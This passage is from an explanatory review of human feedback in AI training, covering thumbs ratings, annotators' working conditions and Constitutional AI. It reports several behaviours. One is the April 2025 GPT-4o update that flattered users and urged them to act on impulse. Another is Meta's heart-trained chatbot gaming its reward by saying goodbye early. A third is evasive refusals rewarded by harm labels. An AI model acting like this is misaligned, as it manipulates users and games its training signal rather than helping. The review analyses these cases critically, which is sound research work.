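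The developer can't detect the problem from the counts alone, because the same 80 and 100 clicks would arrive if only 44% of answers were satisfactory and everyone clicked 1.8% of the time. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated biased clicking on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the clicks missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough information about how response rates differed. Without it, similar corrections missed by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can get the necessary figures from its own feedback channel. But the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up depends on both the quality of the answers and how readily people click, so a company would be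 safer asking a random sample of users. Being prompted may still change what people say, though, as it seemed to in the virtual-reality robot experiment.

*Constraining Participation* reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, mostly young and mostly men. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. Of the 78 people who hadn't given any feedback through the interface, about a third said they didn't know they could. Among those who had used the buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These answers imply a much higher rate than Google's 2% of conversations. The survey sought people who gave feedback, and the products differ, but people may also overestimate how often they click.

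Product makers can also learn from what users type next, which takes no extra effort from the user. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify developers' follow-up messages and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs ratings. The labels matched human judgments in 75% of a sample. But negative messages outnumbered positive ones about seven to one, perhaps because users have to reply to correct a bad answer but not to accept a good one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, since satisfied users often leave without replying.

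### Liking an answer before its consequences

People usually click before they know how an answer will turn out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs up than average.

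The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Ratings were again above average where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted against their values, for example by sending a message the AI had written for them. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. People who had adopted a false belief mostly didn't know it, while those who had sent a message often wrote that they wished they hadn't. But the classifier also used regret as one sign that someone had acted against their values, so some of the difference comes from the method.

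This is only a correlation among people who chose to rate. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. The finding also doesn't mean that every model trained on human feedback will encourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts to test one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering answers.

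### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure involving one-click feedback is an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

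OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave the first explanation, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Some press coverage blamed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), for example, reported that the problem "seemed to stem from" their use.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several causes. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes included ones to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and to the freshness of its training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had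 been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights it gave these signals, but an invented example shows how adding a signal can weaken an existing one. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would reward the candid answer. If the main signal counts for 60% of the total and thumbs for 40%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training now rewards flattery even though the main signal's scores haven't changed.

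Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a trial seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get thumbs up would probably do well on those ratings, even if it had learned to win approval by flattery. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

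Afterwards, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, try some models with volunteers first, and weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. It didn't say it would stop using thumbs ratings, which it described as often useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

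OpenAI's users were satisfied with the answers, but nobody reported how they felt about giving feedback. The case shows that easy feedback can favour pleasing answers, but it doesn't show that feedback which takes more work would have avoided the problem. The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If so, users might still reward flattery when they spend ten minutes writing a review, while one-click ratings from people who didn't write the prompt might avoid the problem.

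### An experiment with heart reactions

Han and colleagues' work at Meta gives clearer evidence of what one-click feedback does to a model, because they varied only the weight given to that feedback. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the heart-based reward model, then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

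| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons. The safety score also fell in both versions trained on hearts. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

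People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye before users had finished. The most heavily trained version sometimes said it turn after turn, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Hearts carry some useful information, since new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using Meta AI a week or two later. But that correlation existed before anyone trained a model to collect hearts, and it may not hold afterward. A model can collect hearts by saying goodbye warmly, which won't necessarily keep people who use it because it is helpful.

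### What eBay users wanted from feedback tools

Whether people find the buttons satisfying to use is a separate question. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback. They asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to evaluate the feedback tools in some of these products. They then built a clickable prototype and tested it in one-hour interviews with 13 eBay buyers and sellers in the United States. The buyers and sellers imagined that an AI feature had gone wrong and showed how they would report it.

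The participants mostly preferred thumbs to the alternatives. One said a five-star scale had "too many shades of gray". Participants also wanted a short list of common problems to choose from and a box for comments, partly because these made it seem more likely that someone would act on the feedback. Most were happy with eight preset options. They liked being thanked, and several could imagine wanting to take back feedback they had sent in anger.

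Some participants with a serious problem to report, such as harmful content, skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it, because they thought the buttons were only for voting. A company that relied on the buttons could therefore miss some of the most important complaints. People also disagreed about whether a thumb applied to the answer or the whole feature, even when the feature was simple. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option and labels that show what the thumbs refer to.

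They also recommend making the extra questions clearly optional, since someone who thinks they have to give details may leave without submitting even the thumb rating. The advice is sensible, but they didn't measure response rates or train a model on the feedback. Their participants had also agreed to spend an hour on the subject for $50, so they were probably more patient than ordinary users. eBay funded the academic researchers, employed the other two researchers and reviewed the paper, although the academics ran and analysed the interviews.

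In the 2023 ChatGPT survey, 76% of respondents had used the thumbs but only 29% had written a comment, which may partly reflect the extra effort of writing. The survey doesn't show whether offering a comment box discourages people from clicking. To find out, a company could randomly show some users the thumbs alone and others the thumbs followed by optional questions, then compare the number of clicks and the models trained on each set of feedback. If the company recorded each thumb immediately, with a few seconds to undo it, it would keep the rating even when users abandoned the questions.

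### Estimating which users are reliable

Companies can test hired annotators with questions that have known answers, but they can't easily do this with users, who ask their own questions. Cai and Li propose an alternative for the times when ChatGPT shows someone two answers and asks which is better. The company would secretly take one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Someone who reads carefully should pick the stronger model's answer more often than someone who clicks at random:

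P(picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often people in general prefer the stronger model's answers, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and a random clicker about 25 times. An algorithm estimates η for each user, and the company discards feedback from the least attentive users.

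Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. In four experiments, keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. The method works only if the two answers come from models that differ in quality. When both came from the same model, filtering did not change the win rate.

The simulated users either chose the answer that a reward model scored higher or clicked at random, so the experiments tested only whether the method could remove noise. Real users may also have unusual tastes. Someone who reads every word but prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look careless, and the company would discard a sincere preference. If the stronger model also flatters more, a user who always picks flattery would look like an excellent teacher, and the filter could make the GPT-4o problem worse.

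Scarce feedback is another obstacle. The 372 developers at Google left about 200 thumb ratings in nine weeks, roughly one for every two people. At that rate, the average developer would need about 16 years to supply 50 ratings. Prompting users to compare two answers would collect feedback faster, but it would interrupt them and give them more to read, losing some of the ease that made one-click feedback attractive to the company.

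## Does the teacher's burden count for its own sake, and should an AI take over the work?

A ChatGPT user who dislikes the thumbs buttons can ignore them, but a hired annotator who ignores the next item may lose pay or even the job. The annotator's burden would matter even if it never affected the data. If two ways of labelling violent text cost the same and produced identical labels, but one gave some annotators nightmares, choosing that one would be wrong because it would hurt people without helping anybody.

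The choice is harder when the gentler method costs more. A developer could argue that annotators agree to the work and that the wage compensates for its unpleasant side. This argument is reasonable for boredom, which many people will put up with for money, but weaker for lasting psychological harm. Agreement also excuses little if people don't know what they will see or can't afford to say no.

### Pay, pressure and disturbing material

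Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that outsourced workers in Kenya were paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, described Kenyan workers as still underpaid for training AI, moderating content and working behind sex chatbots. Some of them are now campaigning for better conditions through the Data Labelers Association.

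American data workers report similar problems. The union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 of them and interviewed 15 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour.

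The union campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages may not hold for data workers in general. But they show why some people can't easily refuse a task. A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. More qualified workers may not be much freer to refuse. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a higher tier of AI trainers that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

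Some of the material is distressing. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) gives the example of a system for writing autopsy reports, whose training material people must first sort and annotate. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists the harms that researchers have documented among people who do sensitive content work, including burnout, secondary trauma, changes in their beliefs and post-traumatic stress disorder. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that research on supporting these workers has focused on full-time content moderators. Crowd workers increasingly do similar tasks, often with little or no warning of what they will see, so they can't give informed consent to the risk.

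The same material can also burden some people more than others. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants examined how companies label data for content moderation. They worried that queer annotators would face a steady stream of homophobic and transphobic abuse, on top of the stigma they already live with. Four people's concerns can't show how common this is, but they give developers a reason not to judge the burden by an average, since a slur that one annotator finds tedious may feel like an attack to another.

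### Three roles for an annotator

What a developer owes annotators beyond safety and fair pay depends partly on why it asks for their judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about things the designers don't know, such as whether a claim is true or whether a community finds a word offensive. Or they may have authority, so their decision gives the designers a reason to act because of who made it, much as an election result binds people who think the voters chose badly.

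The psychiatrists' disagreement about whether an AI must remind users that it isn't a professional shows how the roles differ. A designer who wanted them to extend the company's judgment would announce the company's rule and correct anyone who departed from it. A designer who wanted evidence would ask what each psychiatrist had seen in practice. Neither approach would give the psychiatrists the final word. In Coyne's account they have no claim to it, because annotators gain authority only as a random or representative group of the public, and probably only if the designers have agreed to accept their decisions.

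Coyne explains how each role should affect the choice of annotators and the checks on their work, and calls for interviews and other first-hand studies of annotators' experience. But Coyne doesn't say what the roles imply for that experience, so the last column of the table is an inference from Coyne's account.

| Role | Choosing and checking annotators | What annotators would need |
|---|---|---|
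| Extension | Pick people who judge as the designers would, and test them against the designers' own labels | Clear rules, worked examples and quick answers to questions |
| Evidence | Pick people who know the subject, or a cross-section of the public if the question is about public opinion | Time, training and freedom to report what they really think |
| Authority | Pick a random or representative group, and don't treat disagreement as error | A decision that takes effect, and a way to see that it did |

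When OpenAI's researchers trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they wanted annotators to apply the researchers' standards. As Coyne recounts, they wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A stronger sense of control could make annotators worse at this job, because people who feel free to follow their own taste stop applying the designers' rules. But having to keep approving answers they think are wrong is a burden on annotators, and the NASA-TLX has no question about it.

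Annotators who supply evidence need conditions that let them judge well. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had a set time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. A developer that hires people for their knowledge and then rushes them wastes that knowledge. Pressuring annotators to agree is also a mistake when the question is about public opinion, because their disagreement is part of the answer.

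Giving teachers authority requires the most from the developer. The fake feed sliders made some people feel in control when they weren't, and a public consultation could do the same. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control of their judgments. The company then appears to share the blame for harmful answers with people who had no real power over those answers.

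When instructions are vague, annotators have to guess which role they have. Coyne's example is OpenAI's request to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean by the company's standards, the community's or the annotator's own. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. Clarifying the role would take little effort and would probably also make the work less frustrating.

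Developers have a duty not to traumatise annotators, whatever their role, because annotators are people who can suffer. The duty is the same whether or not the designers can overrule the annotators' labels.

### Do people who help write the rules feel heard?

A developer could give the public authority by letting it write the rules that an AI judge applies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,002 American adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants had to be somewhat familiar with generative AI, because people in a pilot who weren't had submitted confused or irrelevant rules. They were told in the invitation that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab" (Anthropic). They proposed 1,127 rules, such as "AI should be respectful", and cast 38,252 votes.

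After removing duplicates, nonsense and rules they considered irrelevant or unworkable, the researchers had 275 left. They sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

consensus = P(agree, group 1) × P(agree, group 2)

Rules with a score of about 0.72 or more went into the constitution. A rule that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included, while a rule that everyone in the first group but only 70% of the second supports scores 0.70 and is excluded. If the first group is twice as large as the second, 90% of all participants support the excluded rule. The formula protects the smaller group from being outvoted, which is a defensible aim, but the researchers, not the participants, chose it.

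The published results don't measure whether participants felt heard. The researchers offered a feedback form in case anyone had a bad experience and say they received no such complaints. That is weak evidence, because people who feel ignored may not bother to fill in another form.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) did ask, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. The chatbot turned each person's answers into "values cards", short descriptions of what they thought mattered in that situation. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", a map with links from each card to the ones people considered wiser.

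In this study, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their value wasn't voted the wisest. This is good evidence that people can accept a collective result that doesn't put their view first. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what was important to them, though the interview may have shaped the values they recognised as their own. The study can't show that an AI would act on those values, because the researchers left training a model to future work.

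Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and an otherwise identical one on rules Anthropic had written. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two were about equally capable. But the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its rules, so they couldn't say how closely the public's model matched what participants wanted.

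Such a match is hard to judge. The opinions expressed by the public's model were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Since participants had asked for an impartial AI, a model that declines more often may follow their rules better even though its answers are less like their own.

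Participants also voted on general rules without seeing what a model would do with them. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the public's rules included "The AI should always do the right thing", which people can support while disagreeing about every actual case. OpenAI, which funded several experiments in public input, says that many of the teams saw opinions change frequently, even from one day to the next. A participant can therefore feel heard and still disagree with the resulting rule a few days later.

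### How Constitutional AI replaces human labels

The AI judge in Huang's study used a method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional AI*. The first of its two stages begins with a model that people have trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. If someone asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, this model explains how. The researchers then instruct it to criticise its answer under a written principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeat this with principles drawn at random from a set of 16 and train a new model on the rewritten answers.

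In the second stage, the new model produces two answers, A and B, to each harmful request. Another model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities it gives A and B become the label, so if it gives A 80%, training treats A as the better answer with 80% confidence. When this model reasoned in words before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and training on them made the assistant's answers too extreme. The researchers dealt with this by keeping the probabilities between 40% and 60%.

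This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness without any human labels. The researchers combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both. The rest of training was the same as in RLHF.

Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair. When the researchers collected those labels, they asked only for the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". In the new tests, they told crowd workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have narrowed the gap.

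### Was sparing people one of the reasons?

Bai and colleagues give four motivations: using AI to help supervise other AI systems, making the assistant less evasive, making its principles easier to see, and avoiding new human labels whenever the goal changed. Protecting annotators is not one of the four, but they mention it near the end of the paper as a possible benefit, saying developers may no longer need "an army of human red teamers" to do "rather unsavory work". Red teamers are people who try to provoke a model into giving harmful answers.

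Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a 2023 post for a wider audience, gives the point more prominence. The first shortcoming of human feedback it mentions is that people may have to deal with disturbing outputs. The company evidently saw sparing people from this as an advantage of its method, but its research paper doesn't support the claim that it developed the method for that reason.

The original experiment didn't spare people all of this work. Crowd workers had already written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and others judged the finished models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people were still reading ChatGPT prompts, some of them containing sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. An AI judge could therefore protect users' privacy as well as annotators' wellbeing.

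### Where AI and human judgments agree and differ

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested AI judges on 438 pairs of answers about helpfulness, honesty and harm. The largest models were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The researchers had written and ranked the pairs themselves, so the test measured agreement with their own judgment. In Coyne's terms, it showed that a model could extend the designers' judgment, which is easier than replacing independent evidence from other people.

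The 2025 evidence on AI judges is mixed. In the study of Google's coding assistant, AI labels matched human judgments in 75% of a sample, but *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found that AI judges can exaggerate small differences in style.

A figure like 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same pair twice preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Suppose that each of their choices matches their settled preference with probability q, independently of the other choice. Then:

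q² + (1 − q)² = 0.68, so q = 0.8

Under that assumption, even an AI that knew each person's settled preferences perfectly would match only 80% of their individual choices. An AI judge with 75% agreement on such a task could therefore be nearly as good as possible. But it could also share people's obvious preferences and miss the unusual ones, and we couldn't tell from the percentage alone which was the case.

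When an AI and a person disagree, either could be wrong. *AI and My Values* (2026) had an AI infer people's values from their chats and compared the results with a questionnaire the same people had filled in. Where the two differed, the study asked participants whether the AI had found a blind spot or made a mistake. That question is useful in any such disagreement, although an AI's confident description of someone may influence what they say about themselves.

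An AI judge can have high overall agreement with people and still make serious errors about a minority. The participants in *Queering the Audits* worried that annotators unfamiliar with queer culture would label drag performances or queer health discussions as harmful while approving similar heterosexual content. An AI judge could make the same mistake. If a tenth of the items require such knowledge, and the AI agrees with well-informed people on 45% of these and 95% of the rest, its overall agreement is 90% even though it disagrees with them on most of the items that require the knowledge. Because a single model judges everything, it may repeat this mistake thousands of times.

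### Fewer people harmed, and fewer people deciding

The case for using an AI is strongest when the material is disturbing and annotators are only extending the designers' judgment. People then suffer to produce labels that the designers could overrule anyway. An AI judge can apply the same rules without traumatizing annotators and at a tiny fraction of the price. The public may also find it easier to hold the company to account, because 16 published principles are far easier to take in than tens of thousands of private labels.

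The main objection to having an AI take over the work is that it leaves human judgment to fewer people. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, for research purposes. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges the "outsized role" that developers have in selecting an AI's values. Thousands of annotators might notice harms that a few researchers would miss. Bai and colleagues also worry that developers who need less human feedback may release models that people haven't observed closely enough.

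But human annotation may already leave most of the power with the designers. InstructGPT's annotators followed the researchers' instructions, and the researchers favoured applicants who agreed with them. Replacing those annotators would remove little independent judgment. The objection is stronger where annotators use their own discretion or know things the designers don't. In Anthropic's earlier work, for example, crowd workers could largely decide for themselves what "harmless" meant.

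Letting the public write the rules and an AI apply them would answer part of the objection, but whoever selects the AI judge would still have some control over what "respectful" means in practice. Anthropic and its partners also had to merge, reword and leave out many of the public's suggestions, and they weren't sure they had struck the right balance in removing duplicates.

Partial automation can also make the remaining jobs worse. According to *Locating Risk*, people are increasingly left with sensitive and complex content as routine labelling becomes automatic. Suppose ten annotators share 1,000 items a day, 100 of them disturbing, so that each person sees ten disturbing items. If an AI takes over the 900 routine items and the company keeps two annotators for the rest, each of them sees 50. Human labelling falls by 90%, but people still see all 100 disturbing items, and eight annotators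 lose their jobs. In the union's survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A worker who relies on food assistance isn't clearly better off without the job.

A better division of the work would give the AI the disturbing items and have people check a random sample. If people had reviewed 1,000 of the 182,831 harm comparisons in the original experiment, less than 1% of the material, they could have estimated how often they agreed with the AI to within about three percentage points. For a topic that makes up a tenth of the data, the sample would include only about 100 items, and the margin of error would be closer to ten points. The developer should therefore sample more heavily where it has reason to expect mistakes, and have people who understand the topic check those items.

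### Improving the work for the people who remain

Some research teams have adopted protections for annotators. The annotators in *STEMTOX* (2025), who labelled hateful and dangerous memes, saw no more than 50 items a day and had a daily 15-minute wellbeing session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends daily limits, clear ways to opt out, mental health support and sharing difficult tasks across a team. These precautions are sensible, but the descriptions don't show how much distress they prevent. Daily limits and task sharing might also improve the labels, but a developer has reason to adopt them even if they don't.

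Better pay doesn't have to cost much on a small project. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), which involved potentially toxic text, researchers obtained separate ethics approvals and required signed consent. They hired four people at $15 an hour for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. Wages came to about $9,600, and paying $20 an hour would have added about $3,200. Large developers have much bigger wage bills, but they could start by paying workers for time spent waiting or training.

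A right to skip items only works if annotators can use it without losing pay or fearing for their jobs. Paying by the hour instead of per item prevents the loss of pay, and a rule against counting skips in performance reviews addresses the fear. Skipping can also affect the quality of the labels. If queer annotators avoid homophobic abuse, which would be understandable, the remaining labels will come from people who may recognise it less well. Offering those items to other willing annotators with the same knowledge, and recording how many people declined, would protect both the workers and the data.

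Annotators can't use any of these protections unless somebody is responsible for providing them. Workshop participants in *Queering the Audits* observed that layers of subcontractors distance AI companies from working conditions. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) calls for multinational companies to protect data workers around the world and be accountable for their wellbeing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) recommends that evaluations of AI models cover annotators' working conditions, and points to existing standards such as the Fairwork Principles and the Criteria for Fairer Microwork.

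Workers often know best where those standards fail. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 19 data workers in countries including Kenya, Syria and Venezuela have investigated conditions in their workplaces with their colleagues. The American union wants workers to be able to organise without fear of breaking non-disclosure agreements. A developer could write protections for annotators into its contracts with suppliers, publish them, and let workers report violations to it directly. This would give annotators a say in their working conditions, even if they have none in how the AI behaves.
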